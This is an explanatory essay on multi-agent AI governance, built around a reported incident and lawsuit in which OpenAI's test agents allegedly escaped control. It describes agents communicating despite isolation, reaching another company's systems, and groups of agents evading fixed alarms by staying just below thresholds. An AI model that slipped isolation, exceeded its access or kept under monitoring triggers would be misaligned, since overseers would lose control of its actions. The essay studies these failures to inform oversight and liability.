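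The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If true, this would be particularly relevant to whether the company could have foreseen the attack. The number alone is not enough to judge how risky the tests were, because that also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious the incidents were and what counted as losing control. Only incidents before July could have warned the company about the attack.

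Foreseeability may not decide the case. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not for negligence. Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls that it did not have. The state is seeking a court order against the practices, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

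According to Smalley, OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but not that the attack was unforeseeable. If the laboratories already knew about the problem in July, a careful one would have prepared for it.

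This case is easy in one respect, because OpenAI ran all the agents. Suppose instead that different companies had supplied the two harness updates that together gave Bob access to the account BoA, and that Bob emptied it. Each company helped cause the loss, but each could argue that it had no way to foresee the other's update. The customer might then have no one to hold responsible.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a solution modelled on company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. A group of agents would need a similar legal structure, and records good enough to trace which agent did what. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, proposes testing whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. He expects that where several platforms each govern their own agents,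 nobody may be able to settle disputes between them.

### What each answer requires in practice

If interactions are not a separate danger, owners should spend nearly all their effort on components, through better training, tests of individual agents and safeguards around them. If they are, somebody also has to test, limit and monitor the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, of which only "baseline agent safety" is mainly about individual agents.

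| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled links to the outside world, charges for harm to others, automatic pauses, identities tied to legal owners |
| Baseline agent safety | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of the whole network, attacks by testers, tools for investigating accidents |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, safety standards, limits on the concentration of power |

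Like Drexler's checkers, the layers protect well only if they do not share a weakness, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a central body that registers the agents would be useful to several layers, but a company or group of agents that gained control of it could weaken those layers at once.

An owner cannot test every combination of components but can test the ones about to go into use, with the real tools and other agents in place. The owner should also test any isolation between agents by trying to pass a message through it, since the July agents managed to communicate despite theirs.

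**Limiting connections.** Davenport would outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, while 1,200 form 719,400. But limiting the number of agents is a crude measure, since three agents with access to a bank can cause a serious failure, while a thousand that cannot communicate form no working pairs. Tomašev and colleagues would put agents in separate markets and send any request between markets through a monitored gateway. This separation could make agents less useful, because they are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every link that lets them do so can also let harm out.

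One proposal is to change the rules of the market by charging a very small fee for each message, which would barely affect ordinary users but could deter agents that flood a system. At a tenth of a cent, an agent that sends 100 messages to book a trip pays 10 cents, and one that sends 10 million to probe for weaknesses pays $10,000. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents to add data to a shared database, with a much higher fee if, say, 95% of the data is already there. Careful agents may face the same problem as the fishing captains, because safety checks cost money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careless agents may undercut them unless customers will pay more for a certificate.

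Monitoring a whole group of agents will need to be partly automatic, because the agents may act too fast and too often for people to follow. Fixed alarms are also easy to avoid. If an alarm sounds at 1,000 transactions a minute, the group can keep to 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers vary the triggers and keep them secret, as financial auditors do.

Who can apply these measures depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned, distinguish three situations:

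- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims. It can test the whole, cut any connection and switch everything off.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can change the whole alone, and their differing interests create new kinds of failure.
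- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public Internet, where no central authority governs them. Failures can affect whole populations of agents, and many controls depend on public infrastructure or collective action.

An organisation can use this scheme to find out where its control ends before it deploys an agent. But the category describes the arrangement the owner intended, and agents can act outside that arrangement. OpenAI had singular governance over its test, the category with the most control, and its agents still reached another company's systems.

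The DeepMind proposal works best in the first two situations, because somebody has to run the market, charge the fees and order the pauses. Nobody has that authority over the open Internet. An owner's surest measure there is to limit its own agent, for example by letting it compare prices anywhere but pay only sellers on an approved list. That would protect the owner's money from a stranger's agent but would not stop two strangers' agents from harming a third party.
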